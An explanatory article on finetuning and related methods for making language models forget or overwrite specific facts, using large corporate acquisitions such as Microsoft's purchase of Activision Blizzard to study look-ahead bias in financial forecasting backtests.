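# Finetuning a language model to forget or overwrite specific facts, tested on corporate acquisitions

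## What it means for a model to know about an acquisition, and to stop knowing

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, while keeping its other abilities. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the data might be one person's private details, a copyrighted novel or a handful of facts. Researchers often do this by finetuning, which means training the model a little further on a small, chosen body of text. Finetuning can also overwrite a fact, so that the model gives a new answer instead of the one it learned.

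Most of the interest in machine unlearning comes from law. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), engineers and policymakers took up the idea around 2016 to honour the European right to be forgotten. Financial researchers want a model to forget how past events turned out, which its training text usually reports, so that they can test its forecasts of those events.

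On 18 January 2022, for example, Microsoft announced that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of Call of Duty and Candy Crush, for $95.00 a share in cash. Activision Blizzard's press release (2022) put the total at $68.7 billion. Regulators in Britain and the United States resisted, and the purchase did not close until 13 October 2023. *Microsoft just closed its mega $69 billion acquisition of Activision Blizzard* (Chan and O'Brien, 2023) puts the wait at nearly 22 months.

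Suppose a researcher tells a present-day model that it is the end of 2021 and asks which two or three companies Microsoft might most consider buying in 2022. The wording follows a prompt that two researchers at the University of Chicago, Merchant and Levy (2025), gave a Google model in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*. If the model replies "Activision Blizzard", the researcher can't tell from the reply alone whether it came from patterns in what people wrote about Microsoft's games business up to 2021 or from the many later articles about the deal itself.

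### From logits to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Imagine a vocabulary of three words and a prompt that ends "In 2022 Microsoft will probably buy". The numbers here are invented.

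| | Activision | Zynga | Sega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at the start | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Probabilities after Activision's logit falls by 3 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Probabilities after Activision's logit falls by 6 | 1.3% | 72.1% | 26.5% |

Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing. A logit shift of −3 divides Activision's odds against either rival by $e^3$, or about 20. Zynga and Sega keep their old logits but gain probability, because the probabilities must sum to one. They gain in proportion, so Zynga stays 2.7 times as likely as Sega in every row.

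Real company names are often several tokens long. The model produces the tokens one at a time, each conditional on the ones before, so the probability of the whole name is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens.

The model calculates its logits using numbers called weights, which training sets. At each position in the training text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The usual penalty is $-\log p$ for the correct token. Its slope with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus one if the token is the correct one. When the toy model is finetuned on an example whose answer is "Zynga", the first step pushes Zynga's logit up with a force of 0.886, Activision's down with 0.844 and Sega's down with 0.042. A single contrary example therefore pushes harder against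 the old answer when the model gives that answer a higher probability.

But the training program can change logits only by changing weights, and the same weights produce the logits for every other prompt. An edit aimed at one deal can therefore change the model's answers about other deals or unrelated subjects.

### A working definition of knowledge

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of a known fact. It represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and counts a model as knowing the fact if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) keeps the triple but replaces the blank with an ordinary question, which suits chat models better. Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard becomes (Activision Blizzard, acquired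 by, Microsoft), and a model knows about it if it can say who bought Activision Blizzard.

The reversed triple, (Microsoft, acquired, ?), is harder to complete because Microsoft has bought many companies, so there are many correct objects. Petroni and colleagues found that their models did very poorly on some many-to-many relations like this one. The forecasting question also gives the acquirer and requires the model to name the acquired company.

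One correct completion is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany when asked one way and Hamburg when asked another. One of the stricter definitions they consider requires high confidence in the fact, equal confidence in whatever follows from it, and no confidence in anything that contradicts it. By that standard, a model that knows Microsoft acquired Activision should also be confident that Microsoft owns Call of Duty.

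Petroni and colleagues accept that a test with fixed wording gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. This limitation matters more when removing a fact than when looking for one. If the model answers "Microsoft" unprompted even once, that is decent evidence that it knows the fact, but a model that fails a hundred times under one phrasing might still give the answer under another.

### Four things people mean by forgetting

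Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers now use "unlearning" for several tasks with different standards of success. Four of these tasks are relevant to the Activision question.

The simplest approach is refusal, where a developer trains the model to reply "I don't know" whenever the subject comes up. This may satisfy a policy against disclosure, but the model then gives no forecast.

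Overwriting replaces the model's answer with another one. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, separate this kind of editing from unlearning because an editor starts with a chosen new fact, whereas unlearning needs no replacement. Overwriting makes sense when the old answer is out of date. But Take-Two did buy Zynga, so here the editor would have to invent a false answer, such as a purchase by Microsoft.

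Matching a retrained model is a more exact aim. Call the facts or texts to be removed the forget set, and everything else in the training data the retain set. The retrained model is the one that the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this case, and their general definition is

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

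where $\Theta'$ is the edited model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one and $\tau$ the tolerance. The $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a probability distribution, since training involves chance and two runs never give quite the same model. The distance can compare weights, or it can compare behaviour on some set of prompts. If a retrained version of the toy model would have given Activision 20 per cent, then 20 per cent is the right answer. A logit shift of −3 comes close to it and a shift of −6 badly overshoots. So does a blanket refusal.

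Erasing a fact from the weights requires more than matching behaviour. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find and delete the entry for one deal in a model's weights, as they could in a database. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, makes a similar point and presents methods that merely suppress the output as the pragmatic fallback. An edited model can give all the right answers and still contain the fact in a form that further training brings back.

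A model may also name an acquisition that was not in its training data. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model may still draw something that resembles him. Similarly, a model whose training text ended in 2021 could name Activision Blizzard as a company Microsoft might consider buying. That would be a good guess, and finetuning should not aim to remove it.

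Researchers disagree about whether Merchant and Levy's method counts as unlearning, since it leaves the large model's weights alone and adjusts its logits as it generates text. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as external filters, because the learned information is still in the weights. Merchant and Levy call theirs unlearning because it approximates the output of a model that never had the information. The objection seems right for privacy, since anyone who obtains the weights also obtains the fact. It matters much less to a researcher who runs the model privately and reads only its forecasts. That researcher needs the forecasts to resemble the retrained model's, and the definition above allows a comparison of behaviour.

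### Why a forecaster wants the retrained model

A backtest runs a forecasting method on past data to see how well it would have done. Look-ahead bias is the error of letting the method use information that nobody had at the time. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, warns that this error inflates backtest scores and that the inflated performance disappears in real use.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) give a stark example of the problem in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the shares rose or fell that day. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares traded up by roughly 318 per cent.

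Kodak is an extreme case, so the wider sample is better evidence. Gao and colleagues had the model predict next-day returns from news headlines, and its predictions worked better for the companies and dates on which it showed this kind of recall. A one-standard-deviation rise in recall strengthened the forecast's effect by about 32 per cent. The pattern disappeared for 2024, after the model's training text ended.

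*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this "parametric look-ahead bias" because the leaked information is in the model's weights, so auditing the input data cannot reveal it. Testing only on events after the training text ends would avoid the leak, but that period is too short for reliable statistics.

The ideal remedy is a model as capable as today's best whose training text stops at the chosen date. Merchant and Levy call this model Q and the original model they have P. They consider Q out of reach because training a frontier model just to run backtests would cost too much, and because developers have only recently collected much of the text such models need, so there may not be enough older text. Small versions exist, such as *DatedGPT* (2026), a family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and only 1.3 billion weights each.

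A forecaster who doesn't have Q wants P to answer as Q would, including Q's lucky or well-founded guesses. Making the known outcome seem as unlikely as possible would replace a bias towards that outcome with a bias against it. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) illustrates this with the 2008 financial crisis. If the true expectation of a recession beforehand was 20 per cent, a model that has over-unlearned the crisis will give a lower figure, and a bank that used it for a stress test would be falsely reassured.

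### Why acquisitions make useful test facts

An acquisition is easier to work with than a company's reputation, which drifts over years and has no agreed value on any given day. The Activision deal was publicly announced on a known date, and it either went through or did not. The question of who bought the company has one right answer, so a program can check a model's answer by searching it for the buyer's name.

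A question about an acquisition also has plausible wrong answers, which help a researcher distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one that is damaged. An internal Microsoft watchlist from April 2021 included Sega, Bungie, Zynga and Niantic, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft explored buying Sega, Bungie and IO Interactive*. "Zynga" is therefore a reasonable forecast for 2022, while gibberish or the name of a bakery chain suggests damage.

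However, the watchlist came out in the court case over the Activision deal, after the deal was announced, so a model that names Sega may be drawing on a different kind of hindsight. Removing only the deal would leave that hindsight in place, and in general, forgetting a list of deals removes less than a cutoff date would. The long gap between announcement and completion also matters. By the end of 2022, everyone in the industry knew that Microsoft planned to buy Activision, and a forecaster placed at that date should know it too.

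Merchant and Levy used 41 large acquisitions by listed US companies, including the purchase of Activision Blizzard. Their original model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights. They divided the deals into sets of 20 and 21 and used each in turn as the set to forget. They finetuned two small models from the same family on question-answer pairs about the deals, one on the facts to forget and the other on the facts to keep. They then used the difference between the two to shift the large model's logits, a method they call divergence decoding. With this shift, the large model named companies in the forget set significantly less often when asked the forecasting question. They had no Gemma trained without those deals for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how often the large model should have named those companies.

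## Deciding whether finetuning is needed

Before finetuning, a researcher can try two other ways of getting a forecast without hindsight. The easier way is to tell the original model to ignore whatever happened after a certain date. The more thorough way is to use a model whose training text ends before that date, but such a model is usually small and much weaker.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

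The instruction takes only one sentence and can be given to any chatbot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested it on nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training text ended, so every model had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training text ended, so no model had seen them. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023, when all the questions were still open.

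Each model gave a probability of "yes". Its Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a model could really pretend not to know, its score on the old questions would rise to match its score on the new ones. The share of the gap that remains is

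$$\frac{B'_{\text{new}} - B'_{\text{old}}}{B'_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the average score without the instruction and $B'$ the average score with it. To take invented numbers, suppose a model scores 0.10 on the old questions, 0.17 on the same questions after the instruction, and 0.24 on the new ones. The instruction has then closed half the gap. Across the nine real models it closed 48 per cent and left 52 per cent.

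This comparison assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard, and they seem to be. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the old set and 0.243 on the new one, based on predictions made in each question's first two weeks. Li and colleagues also tested both models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136, better than GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both.

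The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress than obscure business figures. If so, results for large acquisitions may be closer to those for politics, because large acquisitions are also heavily reported.

Some failures are obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications. But most failures leave no trace in the model's written reasoning. In the three models trained to reason at length, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067). The absence of such references is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is free of later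 knowledge.

### Why indirect questions are harder

Instructing a model to ignore a fact works best when that fact is the direct answer to the question. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) shows this with three sets of questions for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

The factual set includes questions such as who the US president is, with a cutoff in 2022. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. The semantic set tests what a word meant before a newer sense appeared. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The models succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on this set, by a lenient measure that counted any movement towards the old meaning.

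The counterfactual set contains questions about facts that a later event changed. With a 2018 cutoff, a model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody yet knew that the pandemic would delay them to 2021. The success rate fell to about 19.2 per cent on this set. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so leaving the pandemic out of the answer isn't enough. The model has to identify that the date it learned depends on an event after the cutoff, then infer what people would have expected without that event.

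Forecasting questions are often like this. A model told not to name Activision Blizzard might comply but still give too high a figure for Microsoft's 2024 gaming revenue, because the reported figure includes Activision's sales.

Models trained to reason did much better on the counterfactual set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Li and colleagues found that such models leak more, but on a different kind of task. A model can derive the old answer to an Olympics question from the four-year cycle, but it has no such rule for forecasting whether two countries will agree a ceasefire, and whatever it remembers can shift the probability it gives.

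### Improving on the plain instruction

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short sentence or two before it answers. The model either restates its cutoff date ("self-recall") or states a relevant fact from before the cutoff, with the year ("question-recall"). The paper tests both methods on only the counterfactual questions that every model could answer correctly without a cutoff, so its baseline isn't comparable with the 19.2 per cent above. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the right answer for the cutoff date.

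| Model | Plain instruction | With "think step by step" | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Asking for free reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues think the reasoning brings up later facts, which then decide the answer. The two recall sentences are easy to add and improve results, but they leave between 30 and 41 per cent of the answers wrong. Errors remain even on direct questions. Asai and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The recall sentences raised the rate of correct denials from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent. The model could date all of these events correctly when free to do so.

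In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and train the model to judge what it may use. This is also finetuning, but it teaches a general rule about dates rather than a list of facts to forget. Each training example contains a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, writes a critique that points out anything in the answer from after the cutoff and ends with a verdict. The smaller model learns to produce the critique and the verdict. After training, it answers questions normally, without writing critiques.

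On short questions about events after the cutoff, this training cut the leakage rate of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 76.75 to 0.75 per cent, while ordinary finetuning on correct answers left it at 35.50 per cent. The rate for the 14-billion-weight version fell from 69.80 to 5.80 per cent. The gains were far smaller for encyclopedia-style articles, where the share of claims from after the cutoff fell from 21.82 to 14.04 per cent in the smaller model and from 23.34 to 11.76 per cent in the larger. The headline reduction of 41.89 percentage points is the average of the smaller model's reductions of 76.00 points on short questions and 7.78 points on articles.

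Ding and colleagues' measure also cannot distinguish a good guess from a remembered fact, because it counts a short answer as leaked whenever it matches what really happened. They set some of the cutoffs only one day before the event, when a well-informed person could often foresee the result. The trained 7-billion-weight model matched the outcome in 1.6 per cent of those cases. For a forecaster, such a low rate could be a sign of over-unlearning, because the retrained model would presumably be right more often.

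The same caution applies to their figures for larger models. GPT-5.4 gave the real outcome 49.6 per cent of the time with a cutoff one day before the event, and 7.2 per cent with a cutoff thirty days before. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model handling dates near the cutoff poorly, but some of the difference may come from genuine forecasting, since events further ahead are harder to predict. Their comparison of prompt wordings is more useful in practice. "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. The Activision prompt uses the weaker wording, telling the model that it is the end of 2021.

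### Using a model trained only on earlier text

A model whose training text ended before a deal has no information about the deal or about anything that came to light because of it, such as Microsoft's internal watchlist. Prompting or editing a model can't guarantee this. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurately the developers dated the training text.

*DatedGPT* trained twelve models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of web pages. Each round of training took roughly 2,000 A100 hours. The paper sorted pages by the year a web crawler saved them, so a page saved in 2015 may be much older but can't report events from 2016. The question-answer pairs used to teach the models to follow instructions could still have revealed later facts, because a present-day model wrote them. The researchers therefore kept only pairs made up of words from a dated source page and a fixed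 list of connecting words. To check the cutoffs, they measured the probability each model assigned to company news headlines from different quarters. The 2020 model assigned steadily lower probabilities to headlines after 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern after their own cutoff years.

The ChronoGPT family reaches further back. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) made one version for every year from 1999 to 2024. They had only 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, which they ran through the first model about three times, and they updated it year by year with another 65 billion. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned these into chat models. They used GPT-4.1 to screen out training conversations that referred to anything after 1999, though they acknowledge that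 this filter can make mistakes. They then tested all 26 versions on presidents and major events from after each one's cutoff, and no version answered any correctly.

A model free of hindsight can still be a poor forecaster. The 2012 version of ChronoGPT continued a list of presidents with Bill Gates as the winner of the 2020 election. In an automatically judged test of general instruction following, ChronoGPT's chat versions beat Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of about the same size trained on some 31 times as much text, only 12.6 to 16.8 per cent of the time. The DatedGPT models score about 25 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, which is about what guessing would give. Ordinary models of that size do hardly better, so the weakness comes from their size and not from the date limit.

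Larger dated models are starting to appear. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained one with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It averages 58.1 per cent on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 48.9 for ChronoGPT and 69.2 for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size. Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance "very little". This is fair for completing everyday sentences, where their model comes within 4 points of Gemma 3 4B. But it trails Gemma 3 4B by 27 points on easy school science questions, and the ordinary Gemma with only 1 billion weights matches its overall average.

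A small dated model is enough for some tasks. When the DatedGPT researchers had models label news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, a one-standard-deviation improvement in DatedGPT's label was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary model more than twice the size, was 0.295. However, the headline contains all the evidence that task requires. Naming a company that Microsoft might buy takes broad knowledge of the games industry, so a weak model is likely to produce gibberish or an implausible answer such as a bakery chain.

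Commercial dated models may offer more. *Look-Ahead-Bench* tests three from a firm called PiT-Inference, all with an effective cutoff of January 2020 and the largest with over 500 billion weights. These and three ordinary models managed a portfolio of five technology shares over six months of 2021, which the ordinary models' training text covered, and again over the second half of 2024, which it did not. Relative to simply holding the shares, the ordinary models did 15 to 22 percentage points worse in the second period than in the first, while the dated ones did slightly better. Two periods and five shares are very little evidence, and the paper calls itself a proof of concept. A simple rule of buying recent losers, which uses no hindsight, also did 11 points worse in the second period, so hindsight may not explain all of the ordinary models' decline.

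### When finetuning is the better choice

Finetuning suits a researcher who can list the facts to be forgotten, such as forty-one named acquisitions, rather than one who wants to remove everything after 2021. Merchant and Levy suggest that their method could handle a whole period by finetuning one small model on text from before a given year and the other on text from after it, but their acquisition experiment covers only named deals. A dated model is the better first option for someone who needs a clean cutoff at a date, though most come in yearly steps. For a deal announced in November, the latest safe version would lack ten months of news that a forecaster at the time had read.

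To justify finetuning, the task should also need a strong model. If a dated model with 1 billion or 4 billion weights can do the job, it is preferable because it comes with a guarantee, whereas an edit may have missed something. Gemma 3 27B, which Merchant and Levy used, is several times larger than the largest openly available dated model described here.

Finally, editing a model's weights requires a copy of them. The developers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen publish their weights, but the developers of most leading commercial models do not. Divergence decoding needs only the logits for every token at every step, plus some extra computing for its two small models. If a model is available only through a chat window, the researcher can use only prompts.

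A finetuned model can still have the date instruction in its prompt, as in Merchant and Levy's experiment. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort and gives partial protection against later facts missing from the list.

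## Choosing the deals and checking what each model already knows

Merchant and Levy used SDC, a commercial database of mergers and acquisitions, to list the facts that a model would be finetuned to forget. They searched for completed mergers between January 2010 and August 2024 that were worth at least $5 billion and had a public US acquirer. They excluded acquirers that the database classes as financial buyers, buyout firms or limited partnerships. This left 294 deals.

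These conditions apply only to the acquirer. The acquired companies on the final list include Bright House Networks, a private cable operator, as well as Avast and Worldpay, whose shares traded in London.

### Screening the deals with questions

Next, Merchant and Levy tested two models on each deal. Gemma 3 27B was the original model, and Gemma 3 4B was the one from which they would later make both small models. They asked each model four times what the acquirer had bought in the year of the deal. For Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, the prompt would be "What firms did Oracle acquire in 2016? List without explanation." A deal passed if the acquired company appeared in at least three of the 27B model's answers and at most one of the 4B model's.

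The 27B model must already know a deal, or it has nothing to forget. The 4B model must not know it, because divergence decoding depends on how much finetuning changes the small models' logits, and finetuning on a known fact changes them less.

Four tries give only a rough measurement. If the 4B model names a company half the time, it still has about a 31 per cent chance of naming it at most once in four tries, so the final list may contain some deals that the model partly knows. The model also has to name the acquired company given the acquirer, which is the harder direction, so it could fail and still answer correctly when asked who bought NetSuite. Asking in both directions would catch some of these cases.

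In the last round of screening, Merchant and Levy used the forecasting prompt, which asks what companies the acquirer "might most consider acquiring" as of the end of the previous year. They don't state the criterion for passing, but presumably they kept the deals for which the 27B model named the company that was acquired. This left 41 of the original 294 deals, or 14 per cent. That figure doesn't estimate how often hindsight leaks into forecasts, because the earlier round had already removed the deals that even the small model knew, and those are probably among the most likely to leak.

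They also don't specify whether the year in the prompt is the year the deal was announced or the year it was completed. If it is the year of completion, the prompt doesn't test for hindsight in cases like Activision Blizzard, where the deal was already public by the end of the previous year.

Finally, Merchant and Levy sorted the 41 deals by date and assigned them alternately to the two sets, with 21 in set A and 20 in set B, so both sets cover a similar spread of years. Set A runs from Caterpillar's purchase of Bucyrus to CVS's purchase of Oak Street Health, and set B runs from FirstEnergy's purchase of Allegheny Energy to Broadcom's purchase of VMware.

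It also helps that the sets are nearly equal in size. In their 2026 follow-up, Merchant and Levy used a retain set about nine times as large as the forget set. They warn that if they had finetuned one small model on each set, the two models would have differed in how much training they received as well as in the facts they were trained on.

### What the selection does to the result

The screening leaves moderately well-known deals, which a large model can recall and a small one mostly can't. Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn and Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods were both worth far more than $5 billion, but neither is among the 41, probably because the 4B model named them. The screening also drops deals that the 27B model couldn't recall. The experiment therefore tests divergence decoding on the deals that suit it best. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, but success on these deals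 doesn't imply success on better-known ones like LinkedIn.

Choosing deals by the forecasting prompt has two further effects. The first is that the selection run overstates the baseline for the edit, which is later tested with the same prompt. Suppose the 27B model would name each of 100 acquired companies half the time. It would name about 50 of them in a single run, and those deals would be chosen. In a second run it would name only about 25 of those 50, even without any unlearning. To get a fair baseline, a researcher has to run the unedited model again on the chosen deals and compare the edited model with that second run.

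The prompt also favours deals that were easy to guess. The list includes Dollar Tree's purchase of Family Dollar, which an analyst who had never heard of the deal might well have suggested, since both companies run discount chains. The right naming rate for the 41 deals is therefore above zero, and it may be higher than for large acquisitions in general.

The questions also contain some hindsight. Each is about a company that made a large acquisition in the given year, and every deal went through. Someone forecasting at the time wouldn't have known which companies were about to buy. Because the sample leaves out companies that made no acquisitions that year and deals that collapsed, it can't show how the edit affects forecasts about them.

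### A small sample with repeated acquirers

Forty-one deals are enough to detect a large fall in how often the model names the acquired company, particularly because the test uses the same deals before and after the edit. They are too few to make finer comparisons reliably, such as whether the edit works better for technology companies than for drug makers. If a model names half of 41 companies, and each deal counts once, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 15 percentage points either side of 50 per cent. For a set of 20 deals, it extends about 22 points.

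Merchant and Levy report 99 per cent intervals, with standard errors calculated after subtracting each group's average, but they don't define the groups. If each deal is a group, the calculation removes the differences between deals, so the intervals describe how much the answers would vary if they asked about the same 41 deals again. Intervals for a new sample of deals would be wider.

Some of the deals also share an acquirer, and there are only 37 different acquirers in total. Set A contains two purchases by Charter Communications (Time Warner Cable and Bright House Networks) and two by Gilead Sciences (Kite Pharma and Immunomedics). Set B contains two by Oracle (NetSuite and Cerner). Training a model on one Gilead deal may change its answers about the other, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

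Prologis, a warehouse owner, causes a different problem because it appears in both sets. Its purchase of Duke Realty is in set A, and its earlier purchase of DCT Industrial Trust is in set B. When set A is the forget set, one small model learns about Duke Realty and the other about DCT. The difference between them makes the large model less likely to say "Duke Realty" and more likely to say "DCT". The large model might then suggest that Prologis buy DCT, which Prologis already owned. A program that only checks whether the answer contains "Duke Realty" would score this as successful forgetting.

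Alternating by date doesn't balance industries either. Seven of the 21 deals in set A involve a health-care company, compared with four of the 20 in set B, counting Cerner, which makes software for medical records. Forgetting set A could make the model less likely to name health-care companies in general. Using each set in turn as the forget set offsets some of this imbalance but doesn't help with Prologis, which appears in both sets.

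### Frequent facts are harder to remove

Fame matters for unlearning partly because a famous fact appears many times in the training text. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether this repetition makes a fact harder to remove. They began with invented facts so they could control how often each one appeared.

They generated 10,000 biographies of fictitious people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and the employer's city, and wrote 60,000 questions and answers about them. They put half of the people in a retain group and split the rest about equally among a high-count group, a low-count group and a group for measuring side effects. The training text contained ten times as many biographies for each person in the high-count group, reworded so that the models would see the same facts in different sentences.

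Krishnan and colleagues trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on this text. The training data included every biography but only the retain group's questions. By the end of training, the models scored about 80 per cent on questions about the other groups, with little difference between people who appeared often in the training data and those who appeared rarely.

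The researchers then finetuned the models to forget one attribute at a time for either the high-count or the low-count group. They used only question-answer pairs, without showing the models the biographies again. One method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the correct answer less likely.

After the 20-million-weight model was trained to forget where people worked, its score on the questions fell below 20 per cent for both groups. But when completing sentences from the biographies, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the high-count group. A test that used only questions would have missed this difference. The same pattern appeared in the larger models and with SimNPO, another method that lowers the probability of the old answer.

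Training the models to reply "I don't know" was the exception. Frequency made no difference there because the models forgot almost nothing, and their accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98 per cent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the models simply memorised the new reply.

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) explains that this kind of study is practically impossible with most language models because their developers don't disclose the training data. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, a collection called Dolma, so the researchers could count how often a question's subject and answer appear within 200 tokens of each other. They did this for questions about capital cities, questions about who wrote particular books, and a mixed set drawn from Wikipedia.

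They sorted the facts for each subject by count into three equal-sized buckets. They then made the model forget up to 100 facts from the top or bottom bucket, using the middle bucket as the retain set. The table gives the median counts.

| Questions | Rare facts | Frequent facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed Wikipedia questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
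| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

Krishnan and colleagues found that, for the same decline in the model's other abilities, the frequent facts were harder to remove with gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training. Either the model's scores on reworded questions fell less, or they fell but the model still assigned a higher probability to the old answer.

The OLMo experiment is closer to real use, but it can't isolate the effect of frequency. Beijing and China also appear together in many sentences that have nothing to do with capitals, and the model has learned far more about China than about Aruba. The counts also depend on exact names. Shakespeare's authorship of "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" is listed as a rare fact, with a count of 128, because few people write out the full title. Deals would be undercounted in the same way if a count searched only for "Bright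 House Networks LLC". The experiment with invented biographies avoids these problems and its results are consistent with the OLMo results, but it used only very small models.

Frequency may matter mainly because it makes the model more confident. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports an attempt to identify which sentences were in a smaller OLMo model's training data by how strongly they resisted gradient ascent. After an adjustment for how well the model predicted each sentence beforehand, resistance was nearly useless, scoring 0.54 on one group of sentences and 0.40 on another, where guessing would score 0.5. This was a side experiment on one model, and it tested whole sentences instead of facts. But if the result holds for deals, a researcher who can't see Gemma's training text can use the probability Gemma gives the acquired company's name as a rough guide to how hard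 the deal will be to remove.

### Famous deals and obscure ones

Krishnan and colleagues studied methods that change a model's weights, so applying their result to divergence decoding takes some inference. The arithmetic of logits suggests that famous deals are harder to forget there too. In the three-word example near the start, a logit shift of −3 cut Activision's probability from 84 to 21 per cent. If the model had started at 99.9 per cent, the same shift would have left it at 98 per cent. A very famous deal is therefore difficult because the large model needs a bigger shift, and the small models produce a smaller one if they already know the deal.

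A smaller pair of models would know fewer deals, so more famous ones would pass the screening. But Merchant and Levy found that larger pairs were better at removing knowledge tested by questions on a news benchmark, so using a smaller pair might weaken the edit elsewhere.

Obscure deals should be easier to remove, and there is less need to remove them because the large model seldom names them, but they may still influence its answers. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made models forget well-known and little-known subjects from technology, tennis and film, ranked by measures such as Wikipedia page views. They then described a subject without naming it and asked the model to choose another fact about it. For the well-known subjects, models that reason in writing worked out the name they had been made to forget in more than 74 per cent of cases. For the little-known ones, they never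 wrote the name but still chose the right fact 60 to 90 per cent of the time. A model could likewise stop naming an obscure acquired company and still give forecasts that reflect the deal.

Other researchers also prefer moderately well-known facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests its method on events such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, partly because they are connected to fewer other things in the training text than Harry Potter is. Such facts make the experiment more controlled. In a backtest, though, the model is most likely to remember the famous deals, so a researcher whose list includes LinkedIn would need to test that deal separately.

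### A cleaner split

The simplest improvement would be to keep all of an acquirer's deals in the same set, or to use only one deal per acquirer. Either change would prevent an acquirer such as Prologis from having deals in more than one set. A researcher could then pair deals from the same industry and about the same year, and randomly choose which deal in each pair to forget.

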